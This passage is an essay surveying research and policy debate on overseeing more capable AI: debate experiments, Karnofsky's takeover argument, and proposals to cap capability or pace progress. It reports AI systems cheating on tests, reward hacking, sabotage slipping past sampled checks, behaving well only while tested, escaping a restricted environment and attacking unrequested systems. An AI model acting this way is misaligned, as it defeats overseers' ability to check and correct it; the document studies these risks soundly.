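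*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024), an early test of debate, reported that it raised human judges' accuracy from 60 to 88 per cent and AI judges' from 48 to 76 per cent. More persuasive debaters made judges more accurate, while a more persuasive adviser arguing alone made them less accurate. But the debaters had read a text that the judges couldn't see, so debate may have helped mainly by giving the judges missing evidence. It is much harder to help a judge who can see all the evidence but can't follow the reasoning.

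In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) also tested debate on mathematics, programming and logic. Debate beat a single adviser who had to argue for a randomly assigned answer, but when the debaters had no information hidden from the judge, it didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) gives a possible reason for such mixed results. One model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, another criticised it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. The critic helped in three of five pairings. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's claims rather than just summarising them. Neither was true in the other two pairings. A single critique helped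 about as much as a longer exchange.

Developers could also use debate to train models. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) trained a model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker model as judge. Without a critic, the model learned to exploit the judge's errors, so its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge remained reliable for much longer and the model stayed close to its peak accuracy of 74.7 per cent. Peak accuracy was 72.6 per cent without a critic and 77.3 per cent for a model rewarded for correct answers, so debate closed about 45 per cent of the gap between them. But the critic had to be limited to at most 150 words. Without a limit, it wrote more and more and won almost every time, because the judge favoured longer arguments.

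Debate may help people more than it helps weak AI models. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people, in which Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of questions about unfamiliar science and technology. Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, while a single adviser didn't help. However, there were only two possible answers, so even after the debate people did only a little better than chance. They started below 50 per cent partly because the researchers arranged for about half of them to begin with a false belief about the general topic.

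The size of the capability gap matters too. Elasky and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Engels and colleagues that compared four oversight games. Debate worked best for a given gap, but all four failed more often as the supervised system became stronger. In December 2026, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) that the most advanced models are becoming harder to oversee (*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*).

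### If AI stopped at the level of the best experts

Chess programs already play far better than any person, but much of the case for alignment would remain even if AI could never do better than the best human experts at any task.

Karnofsky (2022), in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, argues that AI systems with roughly human abilities could still overpower humanity if there were enough of them. Because training a model takes much more compute than running one copy, Karnofsky estimates that whoever trained the first human-level system could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for a year, or perhaps 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money and rent more computers. Karnofsky compares them to a huge, fast-growing population of skilled people on another planet who are trying to bring down our civilisation over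 the internet.

The number of copies depends on the size of the training run. Suppose a run took 10²⁶ operations and one copy needs 10¹⁵ operations a second, Carlsmith's middle estimate for a brain. One copy would use about 3 × 10²² operations a year, so the same amount of computation as the training run would run only about 3,000 copies for a year. But a company can use more computers than it needed for training. An Nvidia H100 chip does about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so a million of them could run about a million copies.

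A million copies would be hard to supervise even if experts could understand everything the copies did. If each copy produced one piece of work a day, and each piece took ten minutes to check, checking everything would take about 21,000 people working eight hours a day. About 200 people could check a random 1 per cent, and they would soon find a common fault. But if the copies sabotaged only ten pieces, the checkers would have about a 10 per cent chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰) of catching even one. Faster copies would be even harder to supervise because they would produce more work each day.

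Karnofsky argues that trying to turn off the computers might fail because the copies could recruit human allies, rent servers through them, or appear to be working normally while secretly using a company's machines for something else. He also doubts that rival AI systems would protect people if the systems cooperated. But he assumes that they would cooperate against us, and leaves the reasons for later essays. That assumption matters because a million copies that reported each other's misconduct would be much less dangerous.

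Misaligned behaviour doesn't require superhuman ability either. AISI accidentally gave one model an impossible cybersecurity test. The model tried so persistently to cheat that it ran code on an outside service on the open internet to try to get into the institute's evaluation systems. It did no damage, but it set off a security alert. In a later study of automated alignment research, Anthropic found attempts to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 transcripts, or 2.4 per cent.

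In both cases, people found out what the models had done and could understand it. If AI stopped at expert level, people could probably keep doing this, at least for the work they had time to check. Alignment would still matter, but there would be less reason to think people had to get it right the first time.

### What the premise leaves open

The premise doesn't show that a more capable system would have bad goals. According to Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any goal. In Bostrom's best-known example, a superintelligence whose goal is to make paperclips turns everything it can reach, including people, into paperclips. If the thesis is right, intelligence neither guarantees good goals nor makes bad ones likely. To estimate how likely bad goals are, we need evidence about how training shapes what systems do.

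Heylighen (2026) argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that language models have no goals of their own. Living things evolved a drive to keep themselves alive, while a language model produces text for people and gets its goals from their prompts. Heylighen also thinks that models absorb human values from human writing, and that the orthogonality thesis therefore doesn't apply to them. This is a good reason not to assume that AI will want to dominate people as a rival animal might. But the model in AISI's impossible test tried to break into the institute's systems without needing a survival instinct, just by pursuing its assigned task too persistently. Heylighen accepts that such exploitation of badly specified goals is a real problem.

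The premise does not establish how quickly AI will improve. Even if the ceiling is far above human ability, AI could take five years or five hundred to reach it, and slow progress would give people many chances to learn from failures. The premise also does not establish that a misaligned system would take over. The system would need an opportunity, and would have to overcome people who had other AI systems to help them.

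### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to do little better than trained people at forecasting and persuasion, also deny that greater capability necessarily brings power. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that people should focus on limiting what AI systems can do in the world. Companies can give a system access only to what it needs, monitor it, and install automatic cut-offs.

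They also expect companies to test a system on minor tasks before trusting it with important ones. A robot that would turn the world into paperclips to follow an instruction would fail at minor tasks long before anyone gave it a factory. If it were sent to buy some paperclips as quickly as possible, it might ignore traffic laws or steal the paperclips, and its owners would shut it down.

The objection is right that even a brilliant system can do little if it has no access to anything. But AI is more useful when people give it access to their email, money and computers, and companies that refuse may lose business to those that don't. Karnofsky expects people to build AI into companies, and perhaps weapons, because it is profitable. A system could then become powerful without seizing anything.

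Tests on minor tasks also catch only systems that misbehave during the tests. A system that knew it was being tested could behave well until someone trusted it with more important tasks. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an ordinary engineering problem that developers can work on. Their view is more plausible if the testers are at least as capable as the system.

### Is intelligence less useful for long-term plans?

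Barak and Edelman (2022), in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, accept that AI may far surpass people in many fields. But they think its advantage will be greatest in short-term work, such as designing a bridge or writing a program, where people can judge the result on its own merits. Extra intelligence helps less with long-term strategy, because the further ahead a plan extends, the more it depends on events that nobody can predict. They imagine a company with a human chief executive and AI engineers competing against one run entirely by AI, and doubt that the second would have much of an advantage. If they are right, an AI system trying to take over would face people who were almost as good at strategy and had excellent AI tools of their own.

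Barak and Edelman cite test scores from Swedish army entrance examinations. Doctors scored about 1.2 standard deviations above average, but the heads of companies with at least 250 employees scored only about 0.85 above, and mayors about 0.6. If high intelligence were the key to leadership, Barak and Edelman would expect leaders to come from the top 0.1 per cent. But scores tended to rise with company size, and the heads of the smallest companies in the data scored only about 0.4 above average. People also choose leaders for other reasons, such as trust and connections. We can infer little about a mind far outside the human range from differences among Swedish men.

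Barak and Edelman also expected long tasks to be hard to learn by reinforcement learning. If each step has a 5 per cent chance of leading to a dead end, only about 0.6 per cent of attempts survive 100 steps, so the system rarely gets a reward to learn from. Progress has been faster than this argument suggests, at least in programming. The philosopher Dan Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, notes that the length of software tasks that AI can complete with a 50 per cent success rate has doubled every three to four months since 2024. But those tasks have clear results, unlike a ten-year business strategy, so the main claim about strategy remains largely untested.

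A reader of the essay objected that AI would need only one long-term strategy that people couldn't match. Relying on short-term AI for protection is also safe only if that AI is trustworthy, and a chief executive with AI engineers, for example, may be unable to check their work. Barak and Edelman suggest that short-term AI could produce software with mathematical proofs of its security, which people could check by machine. This would help as Lean does in mathematics, but only with properties that somebody can state precisely.

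### Could alignment keep up with capability?

More capable AI can also do more alignment research. In Anthropic's later study, Claude looked for ways to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in other models, including deception and flattery. On benchmarks for each kind, it closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one. For deception, it closed 85 per cent on average, while proposals by six experienced human researchers closed 20 per cent. Unlike Claude, the researchers couldn't test and improve their ideas.

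Anthropic also had Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model that had not yet received most of its alignment training. Within 60 hours, Sonnet had closed 65 per cent of the gap, compared with 72 per cent for the version of Opus that Anthropic released. So a weaker model could largely fix known faults in a stronger one, using only about 2,000 training examples.

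If this continues to work, people may not need to know how to align a superintelligence before they build anything more capable than themselves. Each generation of AI could help align the next, as Burns and colleagues' chain of chess models did on a small scale. But faults could pass from one generation to the next. Even if each handover had a 95 per cent chance of success, ten in a row would succeed only about 60 per cent of the time.

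The ability gap between Sonnet and Opus is also much smaller than the gap between people and a superintelligence would be. The benchmarks measured faults that researchers already knew about, and Anthropic says some failures may be too rare or too new to have a benchmark. It didn't test whether the improvements would last through extensive further reinforcement learning. Alignment research often has vaguer goals than capability research, so AI may speed it up less.

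### The premise without the alarm, and the alarm without the premise

People can accept that AI may far exceed us without being alarmed, as Barak and Edelman and the programmer Maciej Cegłowski do. In his 2016 talk *Superintelligence*, Cegłowski agreed that no physical law caps intelligence at the human level, and said that the smartest possible mind might be twice as smart as people or sixty thousand times as smart. But he thought that intelligent beings often fail to get their way. However brilliant you are, he argued, you can't talk a cat into its carrier. The example is fair as far as persuasion goes, but most owners eventually get the cat to the vet by other means.

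Others are alarmed about AI but don't accept the premise. In 2023, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues, who had together written a well-known paper on the dangers of language models, criticised warnings about hypothetical superintelligent machines. They wanted regulators to address harms companies were already causing, such as exploiting workers, flooding the internet with synthetic text and images, and concentrating power in a few hands. Better alignment might not help with any of these, because a system can do exactly what its developer intends and still harm other people.

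Dan Williams is also sceptical, but worries about where AI is heading. He doubts that superintelligence will arrive within a few years and quickly transform the world, and expects slower, more uneven progress. But he knows of no decisive argument for his scepticism, and thinks even the best sceptical arguments dispute the speed and scale of progress but not its direction. He therefore thinks societies should give serious weight to the possibility that the sceptics are wrong.

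## OpenAI's proposal to limit how far AI exceeds people

If AI has no natural ceiling near the human level, people who want one will have to impose it. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman ask AI companies to agree on such a limit. They assume that AI could exceed people by more than is safe.

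Altman and Brockman propose limits on how smart a superintelligence can become relative to people, which could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. They also propose that a company should have to show it has adequate safeguards before passing each new capability threshold. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), the first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. That threshold may be close, since the UK AI Security Institute has found that the most advanced models are already becoming harder to oversee.

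A limit could matter even if alignment succeeds. Altman and Brockman want people to stay in control of the future, and alignment alone doesn't guarantee that. Suppose a system tries to do what its users want, but its plans are too complicated for anyone to follow. The users can't tell whether it has misunderstood them, and they can't meaningfully choose between its plans, so in practice the system makes the decisions.

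Constantin points out that the proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obey it, or what would happen to those that didn't.

### Limits on level, limits on speed and bans

People who build AI were already discussing the idea. Newton (2026), in *Does intelligence need a hard cap?*, describes The Curve, an annual conference in Berkeley for AI executives, officials and non-profit leaders. In early October, several speakers there said that people may want to limit how intelligent future systems become. They gave few details, and the conference rules prevented Newton from naming the speakers. Newton suggests that a limit could, for example, stop companies from releasing models above a certain level, restrict the use of leading models in AI research, or cap how many copies of a system can run.

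OpenAI's proposal would mainly stop companies from going beyond a certain level of capability, however slowly they approached it. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has instead called for a limit on how fast AI advances, which would leave the final level open. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) argued that AI was advancing much faster because it was helping to build its successors, and that safety work needed time to catch up. Amodei was also alarmed that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack.

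*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on the same day as OpenAI's proposal, gives figures for the speed limit. Companies would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. It has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*).

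In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) finds the 14 days hopelessly inadequate. If Anthropic is six model generations away from AI it can no longer stop, the waiting periods add up to only 84 days. By the same calculation, the longer version would add 360 to 540 days, close to the extra "year or two" Amodei hopes to gain. Both totals are probably too high, because companies could continue research with older models while they waited.

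The faster AI improves itself, the more a waiting period slows it down. Adding a three-month wait makes a six-month development cycle 1.5 times as long and a one-month cycle four times as long. But even with a 90-day wait, a new model's improvements could feed back into research about four times a year. If each round doubled capability, AI would still become 16 times as capable every year.

A ban goes further than either kind of limit. The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until it has strong public support and scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) start from the claim that human intelligence is not a ceiling for AI and end by calling for an aggressive policy response. They expect superintelligence built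 with anything like current methods to cause human extinction.

Bensinger and colleagues also say that programs for games such as Go spent little or no time at the level of top professionals before far surpassing them. If that is typical, a company that meant to stop slightly above the human level could easily overshoot. Chess is a less worrying example, because programs passed the best players at a steady pace.

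### Comparing models with people

A limit "relative to people" requires a scale that covers both people and models, and some critics deny that intelligence has a single scale. OpenAI suggests log-perplexity, which it calls its "closest approximation of model IQ". But log-perplexity measures only how well a model predicts text. Even fairly small models do that better than people, so every leading model is already well above people on this scale, whether or not anyone can monitor it.

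Researchers could link the scale to people indirectly by hiding sabotage in models' work and recording how often human monitors catch it. If the monitors caught 95 per cent of the sabotage from models with a log-perplexity of 0.80, but only 60 per cent from models at 0.76, the first limit might lie between those scores.

The result would depend on the monitors' tools. Altman says limits could rise "as human capabilities grow", and people with better AI assistants are more capable. If the comparison includes any assistant people can buy, each new model could raise the limit on the next one without anyone understanding the models any better. The comparison should probably include only tools people have good reason to trust.

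### What log-perplexity misses

Log-perplexity also leaves out whatever a model learns after pretraining. In response to OpenAI, Kaplan published Anthropic's own curve but argued that log-perplexity is a poor limit by itself. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists some of the evidence. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same log-perplexity, 0.904 and 0.902, but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than either, at 0.876, but scored 137. A limit at 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model.

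Kaplan also warns that a company could change its score by adjusting how it trains a model or formats the test. Another concern is that a limit could push companies towards reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous because models trained that way can learn to exploit their graders' errors.

Ivanov estimates from open models that a limit on log-perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress, because models with the same score keep getting better for other reasons. If so, OpenAI's proposed limit would slow the growth of AI's abilities without capping them. Ivanov isn't sure that the estimate applies to the leading companies' models. The limit might also slow progress by less than estimated, since companies that couldn't improve pretraining would put more effort into other ways of improving their models.

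Still, a limit on log-perplexity has an advantage over a limit on compute, because it takes account of better pretraining algorithms as well as bigger computers. If algorithms become six times as efficient each year, a fixed amount of compute achieves 36 times as much after two years. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom Mowshowitz quotes, called log-perplexity a natural measure to set limits around. Kaplan acknowledges that researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, which would help a company stop before it exceeded a limit.

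I think log-perplexity would work better as a trigger for tests than as the limit itself. When a model reached an agreed score, its developer would have to pause and test what the model could do and how well people could monitor it. The developer would have to test again after reinforcement learning, which can change both. Kaplan likewise wants companies to track several things together, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

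A speed limit doesn't require a scale of intelligence, because a waiting period is measured in days. But someone still has to decide which models are capable enough to trigger the waiting period, and whether a company is keeping those models out of its research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how companies divide their compute.

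### One threshold for uneven abilities

Even a perfect measure of overall ability could hide which systems are dangerous. Suppose the best human scores 100 in each of three fields. One system scores 180 in mathematics, 90 in medicine and 60 in hacking. Another scores 90 in mathematics, 90 in medicine and 150 in hacking. Both average 110, so any limit on the average would either allow both or ban both, even though the first is harmless and the second is better at hacking than any human.

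Real systems are about this uneven. They have proved theorems that no mathematician had managed to prove, but they fall short of Epoch AI's staff standard on its research tasks. A limit based on their best ability would already have stopped them, but a great deal of harm might happen before they reached one based on their worst.

Separate limits for separate fields would be more precise but harder to enforce. A system that is very good at finding flaws in programs can use the same skill to repair them or to break in. Developers may also be unable to hold back one ability while improving others, since pretraining and reinforcement learning on programs can strengthen all of them.

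### Is it a limit at all?

Some critics doubt that OpenAI is proposing a real restriction. In a short commentary, *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) calls the proposal "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". Landymore finds it ironic that the head of one of the biggest AI companies is worried about the speed of AI. OpenAI had said in September, in *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, that it planned to build an automated AI researcher.

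A limit that can rise can still constrain developers. Regulators let companies sell any drug that passes its trials, but most drugs that enter trials never reach the market. This works because the company doesn't judge its own trial and can't sell a drug that fails. OpenAI's proposal has no equivalent of either safeguard yet, so Downes's criticism is fair for now.

The lack of anyone to check compliance may be the easiest gap to fill. In September, Amodei proposed giving outside evaluators employee-level access, much as some bank supervisors work inside banks. Newton reports that Anthropic has adopted the idea and that OpenAI has said it will follow. Penalties are harder to establish. Newton wrote in October that no single company or country could impose limits on intelligence, and that the American government actively opposed such limits.

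OpenAI wants shared rules so that cautious companies don't lose ground to their rivals. In September, after an agent had escaped from a restricted training environment, OpenAI temporarily stopped both training and testing its strongest models, which it says it did "at a real competitive cost". Häggström rejects this reasoning, arguing that anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay doing so, whatever competitors do. But the world might gain little time if one company stopped and its rivals didn't.

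### Restricting access or knowledge instead

Other critics would restrict something other than intelligence. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, expresses a system's effect on the world as

*IKC* + *KC* + *C*,

where *I* is intelligence, *K* is useful knowledge and *C* is control, meaning the actions that the system is able and permitted to take. Each runs from 0 to 1. With *I* = 1 and *K* = *C* = 0.2, the total is 0.04 + 0.04 + 0.2 = 0.28. Halving intelligence reduces it only to 0.26, while halving control reduces it to 0.14.

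Luuk chose this formula to express the view that a system has no effect if it can't act, so the formula illustrates the argument but isn't evidence for it. Luuk also simulated systems that search for useful ideas by testing them. In the simulation, intelligence meant the chance of picking the best idea instead of a random one. When tests were quick, a very intelligent system finished 8.6 times as fast as an ordinary one. When some steps had to wait a long time for permission, it finished only 2.8 times as fast.

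The simulated systems could not get round the permission step, but a real one might hack into a computer or persuade somebody to let it through, in which case its intelligence would increase its control. Luuk accepts that restrictions are weaker in purely digital work, where a system can test ideas quickly, and therefore recommends building in steps that depend on the physical world. But cyberattacks and much of AI research, the areas that worry Amodei most, are digital. Restrictions on access would probably help most if added to a limit on capability.

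### The benefits a limit would give up

Altman and Brockman themselves call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI", partly because AI is helping to find treatments for diseases. Amodei, who opposes stopping or pausing AI altogether, writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If a limit delayed cures by a few years, people would die who could have been saved, and a permanent limit might rule out some discoveries.

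How much people would lose depends on where the limit is set. If it were set at the level of the best human experts, companies could still run a million artificial researchers, which might find many new drugs even if none had an idea beyond a human scientist's reach. But a million copies would also be very hard to supervise. Limiting each system's intelligence would therefore preserve many of the benefits of AI, along with the dangers that come from numbers and speed. To reduce those dangers, companies would also have to limit how many copies they ran, as Newton suggests, which would slow research.
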